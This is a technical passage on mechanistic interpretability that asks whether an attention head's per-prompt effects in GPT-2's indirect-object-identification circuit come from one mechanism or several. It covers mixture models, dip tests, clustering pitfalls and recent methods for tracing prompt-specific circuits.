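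Denoising distinguishes these two heads, with pure effects of 0.821 for head 10.0 and 0.006 for head 5.9. But a second measurement doesn't always separate heads with different roles. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the rest of the model, even though the first group helps and the second harms. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads became less helpful and the negative name movers became less harmful. Without head 8.6, the damage done by head 10.7 fell by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

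Measuring single prompts doesn't remove the problem, because a head can have equal effects on two prompts through different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues make the more general point that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the usual tests equally well.

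## Testing whether per-prompt scores come from one group or several

Across the IOI prompts, the noising effect of head 9.9 has a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. A single bell curve could have those values, but so could an effect of +1.5 on 20% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The bell curve would suggest one mechanism whose strength varies, while the second pattern would suggest that the head matters only under certain conditions. We can't distinguish these cases from the mean and standard deviation, but we often can from the individual effects.

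Psychologists ran into this problem with children's arithmetic. For 15 years they widely accepted that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, because average solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a study that also recorded how children said they solved each problem. The averaged times again fitted the counting-up model, but the children reported using that strategy on only 36% of trials, and most reported at least three strategies. The model explained 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where they reported counting up, but never as much as 40% on the others.

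Siegler could sort the trials by what the children said, but a head's per-prompt effects don't come labeled by mechanism. A researcher has to infer any groups from the numbers.

### Fitting a mixture

A finite mixture model treats the distribution of effects as a weighted sum of simpler distributions, called components:

$$f(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,\psi(e;\theta_j), \qquad \sum_j p_j = 1 .$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of prompts in group $j$. The component $\psi$ is usually a normal curve, in which case $\theta_j$ is the group's mean and standard deviation. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates between two steps. The first computes each prompt's probability of belonging to each group, given the current parameters. The second re-estimates the parameters, weighting each prompt in each group by that probability.

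In this example, six prompts have the effects below, and we start by guessing that they come from two equal groups, A with mean 0 and B with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Effect | Density under A | Density under B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.352 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.73 |
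| 2.5 | 0.018 | 0.352 | 0.95 |

The probabilities for B add up to 2.24, so its share falls from 0.50 to 2.24/6, or 0.37. The weighted means become 0.11 for A and 1.60 for B, and the standard deviations become 0.58 and 0.93. With these values, the probability that the prompt with an effect of 1.5 belongs to B rises from 0.73 to 0.87. The researcher repeats the two steps until the values barely change.

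The likelihood (the probability density of the data under the model) never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so running it from several starting points helps. If each group has its own standard deviation, a group can shrink onto a single prompt and push the likelihood towards infinity. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

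A bigger problem is that a researcher who asks for two groups will get two groups, whether or not they exist.

### Peaks and the dip test

A histogram, the usual first check, can show a single peak even when the scores come from two groups. Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, a result that Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace back to 1904. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward further out. If the means are less than 2 standard deviations apart, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, and their sum has a single peak there. Unequal groups usually need a larger distance, such as 2.72 standard deviations for a 70–30 split.

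Men's and women's heights come from two real groups, but combined they have only one peak in the US survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, although textbooks often use them as an example of two peaks. Men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches. Two peaks would require a difference of about 6.1 inches.

A histogram can also have two peaks when the data come from a single group. A 1914 photograph of 175 college students lined up by height shows two peaks, although all the students were men. Changing the scale can have the same effect. Suppose a model's logit differences are normally distributed around 0. If a researcher converts them to the probability of the right name over the wrong one, large differences pile up near 0 and 1, and the histogram has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the logit differences is above $\sqrt2$ (about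 1.41).

The standard formal test is the dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It measures the largest vertical distance between the sample's cumulative distribution $F_N$ and the closest cumulative distribution that has one peak:

$$D = \min_{G \in \mathcal U}\; \max_x\, |F_N(x) - G(x)| ,$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the set of all single-peaked distributions. The researcher then checks how often samples of the same size from a uniform distribution have a dip at least as large. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. Critical values depend on the number of prompts, and *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised version that uses one threshold for all sample sizes.

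The dip test can't detect two equal normal groups 1.5 standard deviations apart, however many prompts the researcher adds, because together they form a single peak. It also often misses groups that are further apart. Maechler's R documentation for the test, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, gives an example with two groups of 50 whose means are 3 standard deviations apart, and the result is usually not significant. An alternative is Silverman's test, which is based on how much smoothing the data need to leave a single peak. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples.

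Testing many heads makes false positives more likely. At a 5% threshold, 144 heads with one peak each could produce about seven false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of heads, to about 0.00035, keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) uses a stricter threshold, also dividing by the number of observations.

### Clustering a single group

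Clustering makes the opposite error easy. The popular k-means method divides data into a chosen number of clusters so as to minimise the squared distances to each cluster's mean. Given one normal distribution and told to find two clusters, it cuts the distribution in the middle. The cluster means are then the means of the two halves, at

$$\pm\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx \pm 0.80$$

standard deviations. These clusters can look convincing. They account for 64% of the variance, and with 1,000 prompts, a t-test comparing them gives a value of about 42, where anything above 2 would normally count as significant. But the clustering created the difference that the t-test is measuring. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) covers tests that allow for this.

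SigClust, a test from 2008, checks whether the clusters are tighter than those k-means would find in a single normal distribution. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) explains that the test simulates data from one normal distribution, clusters it in the same way, and compares the results. With a single score per prompt, a two-way split that accounts for 64% of the variance would not count as evidence of separate groups, because k-means would account for about that much when splitting one normal distribution.

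K-means can also miss a small group that is clearly separate, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows, and SigClust then fails to confirm that group. This matters for diluted heads. Suppose a head's effects average 0 on 99% of prompts and +5 on the other 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. K-means would cut the main group in half, because that reduces the within-cluster variance by 0.70, while separating the rare group reduces it by only 0.25.

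There are several ways to choose the number of clusters. The spread within clusters is a poor guide by itself because, as Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note, it tends to fall with every cluster added. The gap statistic, from Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compares the fall with what one would expect if there were no groups:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}^*[\ln W_k] - \ln W_k .$$

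$W_k$ is the total squared distance to the cluster means, and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over simulated reference data, often uniform. Cutting a uniform distribution in half divides $W$ by 4, so with a large sample the gap rises from one cluster to two only if the real data do better than that. For two equal normal groups, the results are:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Peaks | Variance removed by k-means | Change in gap from one cluster to two |
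|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single group) | 1 | 64% | −0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 68% | −0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 81% | +0.29 |

The gap statistic correctly leaves the single normal group whole, but it also fails to separate real groups up to about 3 standard deviations apart. On a single score, it is therefore more conservative than looking for two peaks.

The silhouette score compares each prompt's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over prompts, and its maximum is 1. It isn't defined for a single cluster, so it can help choose between two clusters and three, but not between one cluster and several. When k-means splits a single normal distribution in two, the average silhouette is about 0.55, which is easy to mistake for evidence of real groups.

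### Comparing one group with two

Mixture models can detect groups that don't form separate peaks, because they use the whole shape of the distribution. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models by how well they fit, with a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = m \ln N - 2\ln L ,$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of prompts and $L$ the likelihood. Lower values are better. Two normal groups with a shared standard deviation need two more parameters than a single group, which costs 13.8 with 1,000 prompts. If there really are two equal groups 2 standard deviations apart, the second group improves $2 \ln L$ by about 20 on average. BIC would therefore often find these groups, even though the histogram has one peak.

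But this depends on the components having the right shape. Suppose the effects come from one slightly skewed group, and two normal curves fit them better than one by 0.005 per prompt in log-likelihood. With 1,000 prompts, $2\ln L$ improves by 10, less than the penalty of 13.8, so the one-group model has the better BIC. With 10,000 prompts for the same head, the improvement is 100 and the penalty is only 18.4, so the two-group model has the better BIC.

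*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, if the component shape in a Bayesian mixture model is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. This matters for BIC because it approximates Bayesian comparison of such models. On gene-expression data from mouse cortex and lung tissue, the posterior appeared to settle on a number of groups at any large enough sample size, but that number kept rising with more data. It's therefore worth refitting a head's mixture on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 prompts. If the number of groups keeps rising, the component shape is probably a poor choice.

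One can also test two groups against one with the likelihood-ratio statistic, $2(\ln L_2 - \ln L_1)$. Researchers normally compare such a statistic with a chi-squared distribution, but McLachlan (1987), in *On Bootstrapping the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic for the Number of Components*, warns that this reference distribution doesn't hold for mixtures. If there is only one group, the second group's share is zero and its mean could be anything, whereas the standard theory requires every parameter to have one definite value away from the edge of its range. The parametric bootstrap gets the reference distribution by simulation instead:

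1. Fit one normal distribution to the effects.
2. Draw $N$ simulated effects from it.
3. Fit both one group and two to the simulated effects, and record the statistic.
4. Repeat this 999 times and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one. If it is on 19 occasions, the p-value is (19 + 1)/1,000, or 0.02.

A small p-value shows that a single *normal* group fits badly, not that there are two groups. SigClust has the same limitation. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) points out that data from a single uniform or heavy-tailed distribution might not count as one cluster. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) makes a related point about distributions that have one peak but are fit well by two normal components. The scores may therefore come from one group that isn't normal. Ruling this out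 may take further investigation, but a researcher can at least repeat the bootstrap with a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution in step 1. If one such group produces equally large statistics, the evidence for two is weak.

### Variation from the replacement or the estimate

Even when the scores form real groups, the groups may come from differences among the altered prompts rather than the original ones. Suppose half of the altered prompts in an IOI experiment repeat a name and the other half have three unrelated names. The effect of noising induction head 5.5 depends on that choice, so its scores could form two components even if all the original prompts were equivalent.

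A simple check is to draw two random replacements for each prompt and fit the mixture separately to the two sets of effects. If the groups come from differences between the prompts, most prompts will be in the same group both times. If two equally sized groups come entirely from the replacements, only about half will.

Replacement noise can also hide groups. Suppose the true effects form two equal groups with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in each, and the choice of replacement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group, so the means are 2 standard deviations apart and the distribution has only one peak. Averaging over four replacements per prompt halves the noise and reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.72, which puts the means 2.8 standard deviations apart and makes the second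 peak visible.

Attribution scores can also create false groups, because their errors may be large on some prompts and small on others. Exact patching of the head on a sample of prompts from each group can check for this, and takes a few hundred runs for one head. If the difference between the groups disappears, it came from errors in the attribution scores.

### Groups or a continuum

Clustering methods can report several groups when a head's effect varies smoothly with one feature of the prompts. Suppose the effect rises evenly from 0 to 2 as the distance between two names grows from 5 to 25 tokens. If the prompts cover those distances evenly, k-means with two clusters will centre them near 0.5 and 1.5, and with enough prompts a mixture of several normal distributions will have a better BIC than a single one. A plot of effect against distance would show the single trend. A useful general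 check is to regress the effects on measurable features of the prompts, such as length or the model's confidence, and then test the residuals for groups.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) warns that in some applications it is meaningless to ask for the true number of components. Other applications do have a true number, as when an electrode picks up signals from several neurons, but the shape of each component is usually unclear. An attention head could belong to either group of applications.

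Neuroscientists have argued over a similar question for years. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, the firing rate of certain neurons, averaged over trials, climbs steadily until the decision. Either a steady ramp on every trial or a sudden jump at a different moment on each trial would produce this average. Fitting both models to single trials doesn't always settle the question. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports such a comparison for dopamine signals, in which about half the trials fitted a ramp best and about half a jump, so the case for ramps had to rest on other evidence.

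Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, got a much clearer signal on each trial by recording up to 203 neurons at once. The single-trial signals wandered up and down instead of climbing smoothly. Their variance grew over time, and their correlations from one moment to another closely matched those of a random walk. So the average had hidden important variation, but that variation was continuous, unlike the separate strategies in children's arithmetic.

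### Several scores for each prompt

A researcher can also collect several scores per prompt, such as the head's noising effect, its denoising effect, its direct contribution to the logit difference, and its attention to each name. Groups of prompts that overlap on each score alone may separate when the scores are combined.

Suppose two equal normal groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of two scores that are independent within the groups. Neither score has two peaks. But the joint distance between the groups is

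$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.12$$

standard deviations, which is above the limit of 2, so the joint distribution does have two peaks. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the distance falls to 1.58 when one group is higher on both scores. When it is higher on one and lower on the other, the distance is 4.74. A second score that mostly repeats the first therefore adds little unless the groups depart from the usual relationship between the two.

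Sometimes one score contains no information about the groups. For example, a head might have a noising effect of 0.4 on every prompt, but a denoising effect of 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the other half. No test on the noising effects could find these groups, but a histogram of the denoising effects would show them.

Counting peaks is less reliable with several scores. Two normal groups can produce at most two peaks on one score, but Ray and Lindsay give an example where two such groups produce three peaks on two scores. This can't happen if the groups have the same variances and correlations. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) extends the dip test to vectors by applying it to distances computed from random projections of the data. For k-means, the researcher should put the scores on a common scale, since the score with the widest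 range would otherwise dominate the clustering. The vector can include attribution scores for every component in the model if random splits of the prompts serve as a control.

### From a statistical group to a mechanism

Strong evidence that per-prompt scores form two groups suggests, but does not establish, that the head uses two mechanisms. The groups could also come from one mechanism that is strong on some prompts and weak on others.

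Animals in decision experiments often make some errors at a constant rate, however clear the evidence is. This looks like a mixture of attentive and inattentive trials, and researchers had commonly attributed such errors to inattention or slips of movement. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) proposed instead that rats sometimes deliberately try the less certain option. Error rates alone could not settle which explanation was right, so the team changed the size or probability of the reward for one of the two actions. Only the errors involving that action changed, as their explanation predicted.

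In other cases, later experiments have supported the statistical groups. Some researchers fit choices with a hidden Markov model, a mixture model in which each trial's group, or state, depends on that of the trial before. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* reports that researchers using this approach have shown that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states.

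Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, ran an experiment that interpretability researchers could copy directly. They gave young children problems such as 2 + 23, which are hard to solve by counting from one but easy to solve by counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions, counting up rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which the children counted at all.

For a head, the equivalent is to write new prompts that bring out each proposed mechanism. Suppose a mixture model puts 20% of prompts in a cluster with effects near +1.5, and the two names are far apart in most of those prompts. The researcher should write new pairs of prompts that differ only in that distance, predict the head's effect on each, and then patch the head to test the predictions. The prompts have to be new because, with enough features to choose from, some feature will distinguish almost any two clusters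 by chance.

If the predictions hold, distance affects how much the head matters, but the mechanism could still be the same in both groups. To test that, the researcher can change names and positions separately, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit. If the head copies names in one group and passes on position information in the other, changing the names should remove most of its effect in the first group and little in the second. Changing the positions should do the reverse. If each change removes the same fraction of the effect in both groups, the simpler explanation is that the head uses the same mechanism in both, but its effect is stronger in one.

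## Circuits traced for single prompts and for groups of prompts

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt gives more direct evidence than a distribution of scores about whether a head works the same way throughout a dataset. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method called ACC++. It needs one run of the model per prompt and no altered prompt, so its results, unlike patching effects, don't depend on the choice of replacement activation.

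ACC++ traces what makes each head attend where it does. With $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, the match score between positions $i$ and $j$, before the softmax, is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

The sum comes from the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each pair works like a channel, raising the score when both positions carry matching information along it. The residual stream $x_i$ is itself a sum of what earlier components wrote, so one can split the score further, into what each component contributes along each direction. Franco and colleagues call these pieces signals, and trace them backwards from the answer:

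1. Find the components that contribute directly to the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, take the token pairs where it attends strongly and list every signal that feeds into that attention.
3. Use gradients to rank the signals by how much each one adds to the attention weight after the softmax. A signal that raises every token's score equally adds nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.
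4. Subtract the signals one at a time, from the top of the ranking, until the weight drops below a threshold. The subtracted signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the heads that wrote those signals, until no heads remain.

For IOI prompts the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is 0.17 at the 15th token. This is a rule of thumb, and a lower threshold gives larger circuits. The average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 154 edges. ACC++ doesn't trace back through MLP layers, so when an MLP layer supplies a signal, the circuit doesn't show what caused that signal.

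### IOI circuits fall into clusters

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in the ABBA order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") and second in the BABA order ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to").

The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, and listed which connections each circuit used and along which directions. The distance between two circuits is the share of their combined entries that appear on only one list. If two circuits have 150 entries each and share 100, they have 200 different entries in total, 100 of which appear on only one list, so the distance is 0.5. The researchers then built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups of circuits.

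In GPT-2 small, the tree splits cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, the tree has more clusters, which are small and correspond to the wording, and it doesn't split consistently by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the tree doesn't split cleanly by either name order or wording.

This kind of clustering builds a tree from any data, including noise. But the clusters in GPT-2 and Pythia match labels that the clustering never used, which would be very unlikely if the differences between circuits were random. The results also mean that a sensible way to split IOI prompts for one model can be wrong for another.

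The separation between kinds of prompt is weaker when Franco and colleagues compare only which components appear in each circuit. It improves when they compare the connections between components, and tends to improve again when they include directions. So different kinds of prompt share many components, but differ more in what those components pass to each other. A per-head score is a poor way to detect this difference, because it can be equally high on both kinds of prompt.

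### Head 9.9 in both name orders

Head 9.9 is a name mover in both clusters of GPT-2 circuits. Franco and colleagues compared what drives its attention to the indirect object in each cluster. They took the most typical circuit from each, added up the signals arriving at the head, and computed the cosine similarity of the two sums. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite ones.

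The cosine was negative at the last token, "to", and close to zero at the tokens the head attends to. Head 5.9, by comparison, received almost the same signals in both circuits.

A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, based on the passages where that signal was strongest. The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In its circuit, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the description calls the second item in a parallel pair. The S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. (The passages behind this description include a lot of computer code, such as a variable "ballY" that follows "ballX".)

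The typical ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The right answer, Justin, is the first item of the pair, so a signal for second items can't identify it. The head instead depends on signals with vaguer descriptions, such as one for tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. In both circuits, the same five MLP layers also mark the right name as a proper noun, which helps the head attend to it.

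Someone who averaged head 9.9's attention over both name orders would describe its role correctly, but would be wrong to assume that the head finds the name the same way each time. For example, blocking the "second item" signal should disrupt the head much more on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

A single mechanism could also produce a negative cosine. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. If GPT-2 represents "first" and "second" as opposite directions, a single rule, such as attending to whichever name is in the other position, would produce opposite signals at "to" in the two orders. The same rule would also produce opposite signals at the names, but the measured similarity there is near zero. However, the proper-noun signals common to both circuits would raise that similarity, so the two cosines don't rule out a single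 rule.

The comparison also uses only two prompts, which differ in wording and names as well as name order. Franco and colleagues describe the interpretations of signals as suggestive. They tested automatically written descriptions of 13,406 GPT-2 signals, and 63% of the descriptions distinguished the passages where a signal was strongest from random ones better than chance.

They found a similar pattern across languages in the multilingual model mGPT, which used mostly the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits clustered first by name order, then by language. The more distantly related two languages were, the greater the average distance between their circuits tended to be (correlation 0.88), although four languages give only six pairs.

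### Single-prompt circuits can be noisy

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, also look for circuits that explain one prompt, but they choose the edges by attribution score. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count, they found a 1,000-edge circuit for each IOI prompt. On average, each circuit recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on its own prompt. A circuit of the same size, built from scores averaged over many prompts, recovered about 65% on the dataset as a whole. Some of the gap may arise because the second figure is pooled across prompts, so overshoots and undershoots can cancel.

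Wu and Barez give two reasons for the poor results. Gradients are noisy, so an irrelevant edge can still get a high score on a given prompt. The scores also treat each edge separately and miss effects that depend on several edges together. Averaging over prompts reduces the first problem because it dilutes scores that are high on only a few prompts, but this dilution can also hide a real mechanism.

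They also needed a better measure of faithfulness for single prompts, since the usual ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If $L$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, their score is

$$1 - \min\!\left(1,\; \left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{altered}}}\right|\right),$$

where $L_{\text{altered}}$ is the model's performance on the altered prompt. The score is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and it falls equally for overshooting and undershooting. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04, the altered prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual ratio puts the circuit's faithfulness at 2.15, while the new score is 0.

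Their main remedy is to paraphrase each prompt nine times, find a circuit from the original and from each paraphrase, test all ten circuits on the original prompt, and keep the most faithful one. On questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, circuits with only 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model reached an average score of about 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed 51.7% of the edges to do as well.

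Selecting the best of ten circuits by the same score that is then reported will raise that score even if all ten are noise. Wu and Barez therefore checked whether the circuits had anything in common. For one IOI prompt, they compared the ten circuits and a circuit for the whole task, each with 500 edges, and found 66 edges that were in all eleven. Random selection would almost never produce even one such edge, but the 66 edges are only 13% of each circuit.

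A second check, using prompts on which GPT-2 small has a strong gender bias, showed that the score is a useful measure of the circuits. Removing gender-related features found in the most faithful circuit for each prompt reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful circuit.

For IOI, the nine "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, and the best circuit for one prompt could come from another. Two prompts can therefore have quite different single-prompt circuits even when the model processes them the same way. To show that two prompts use separate mechanisms, a study needs to compare the difference between their circuits with how much circuits vary when the mechanism is the same.

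### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Circuits found from whole datasets have the opposite weakness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed prompts from two tasks. One was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model has to remember which things go together. For example, a prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and leave the model to complete a sentence about what box D holds. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

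| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, which suggests that the model solves the two tasks in different ways. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. The mixture circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% with neither.

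When a method selects edges by their average score over a mixture of tasks, the resulting circuit can combine edges used for different tasks. Suppose an edge scores 1 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on entity-binding prompts. In an equal mixture, its average is 0.5. Averaging halves the score of every edge used in only one task, so these edges keep their order relative to each other, and a circuit with a large enough edge budget includes the important ones from both tasks. When researchers then test the circuit on arithmetic, the arithmetic edges produce the answer and the entity-binding edges do little. A circuit with high faithfulness contains enough to reproduce the behaviour, but each prompt may use only part of it, and different prompts may use different parts.

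The same applies to a head in such a circuit, whose average importance could come entirely from half of the prompts.

Rai and colleagues found this pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with their main attribution method, and in seven of nine with a cruder method. In one of the two exceptions, again arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Circuit discovery can therefore mix mechanisms without warning, but it doesn't always do so.

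The mixture needn't be equal either. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues combined IOI prompts with prompts in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence. Once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found from IOI prompts alone.

### Testing circuits on other versions of the same task

Few researchers would mix arithmetic with entity binding by accident. A more realistic worry is that prompts within one task use different mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and ran a transfer test, which checks whether a circuit found on one group of prompts also works on another. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant $i$ on prompts from variant $j$, the shortfall is

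$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and recorded how far the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them. The floor is the difference that only 5% of the draws exceeded, typically about 0.06. Across three models, the results for 136 pairs of variants were:

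| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. It occurs between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. The BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's own 0.59, but the ABBA circuit scores only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scores 0.85. The ABBA circuit could be a bad circuit, since it isn't very faithful even on its own prompts. However, the asymmetry remains when Rai and colleagues patch every edge exactly instead of estimating its effect. The ABBA circuit then scores 0.87 on its own prompts and 0.54 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit scores above 0.9 on both.

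This would make sense if the BABA circuit contained what the model needs for ABBA prompts plus something extra, such as the "second item" signals that Franco and colleagues describe. Calling them two separate mechanisms would then be misleading, because one would contain the other. But partly overlapping mechanisms could give the same result.

Some of the successful transfers are also less impressive than they look, because the test penalises a circuit only for producing less than the model's own effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit made for lists of two scores 1.11. The eight-item circuit passes even though it produces almost twice the model's own effect. It would score 0.02 under a measure like Wu and Barez's, which also counts overshooting as an error.

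The noise floor also has a gap, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts from one variant in half and found a circuit from each half, the two circuits shared 58% of their combined edges. For pairs of variants with one-way transfer, the median overlap was 55%. By this measure, the circuits for those variants differ only slightly more than two circuits for the same variant.

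The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are better evidence of different mechanisms, and their median overlap is lower, at 45%. Three of them, one in each model, compare IOI prompts that use ordinary names with IOI prompts that use labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2, the circuit for names is 0.27 less faithful than the circuit for labels on prompts with labels, and the circuit for labels is 0.13 less faithful than the circuit for names on prompts with names. Another three are entity-binding pairs, which all involve the last item in a list. But some of the seven barely qualify. For the fourth and eighth items in Qwen's lists, the shortfall in faithfulness is 0.301 in one direction and 0.059 in the other, just above the floor of 0.053.

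### Grouping the prompts first

A researcher who doesn't know which variants matter needs a way to find the groups from the model's own activity. Rai and colleagues propose adding one stage before the usual search for a circuit:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of the scores. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
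3. Compress these lists, which have up to about a million entries, to 20 numbers per prompt using principal component analysis.
4. Divide the prompts into groups with k-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the ordinary way.
6. Measure how faithful every circuit is on new prompts of each kind.

Any two subsets of the data will give somewhat different circuits, so as a control they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and find a circuit for each.

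In all three models, the algorithm formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no access to the task labels. For GPT-2, the circuits from these groups were faithful on their own task, but their faithfulness on the other task was mostly near zero. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

Within a task, the results are less clear. On the seven pairs with no transfer, the method put 100% of IOI prompts and 87–99% of entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. But when Rai and colleagues tested the circuits from these groups, different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Random splits produced such a pattern in two of the seven, so the method's advantage is modest given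 so few pairs. On the other 129 pairs, its circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random splits.

The researchers used the gap statistic to choose the number of groups for whole tasks. Within tasks, it typically proposed about ten groups where there were two or three variants, so they set the number to match the variants. In practice, nobody would know the number of variants in advance.

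Cleanly separated groups of prompts don't have to reflect different mechanisms either. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuits found from the two kinds of sum were equally faithful, at 0.93 on the shorter sums and 0.90 on the longer ones. The high-scoring edges can evidently differ between two kinds of prompt even when either circuit works for both.

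Another reason for caution in step 1 is that the groups depend on attribution scores for single prompts, which Wu and Barez found to be noisy when computed with the same method. Random errors would blur the boundaries between groups, while errors that depend on wording or length could create spurious groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat their groups as hypotheses.

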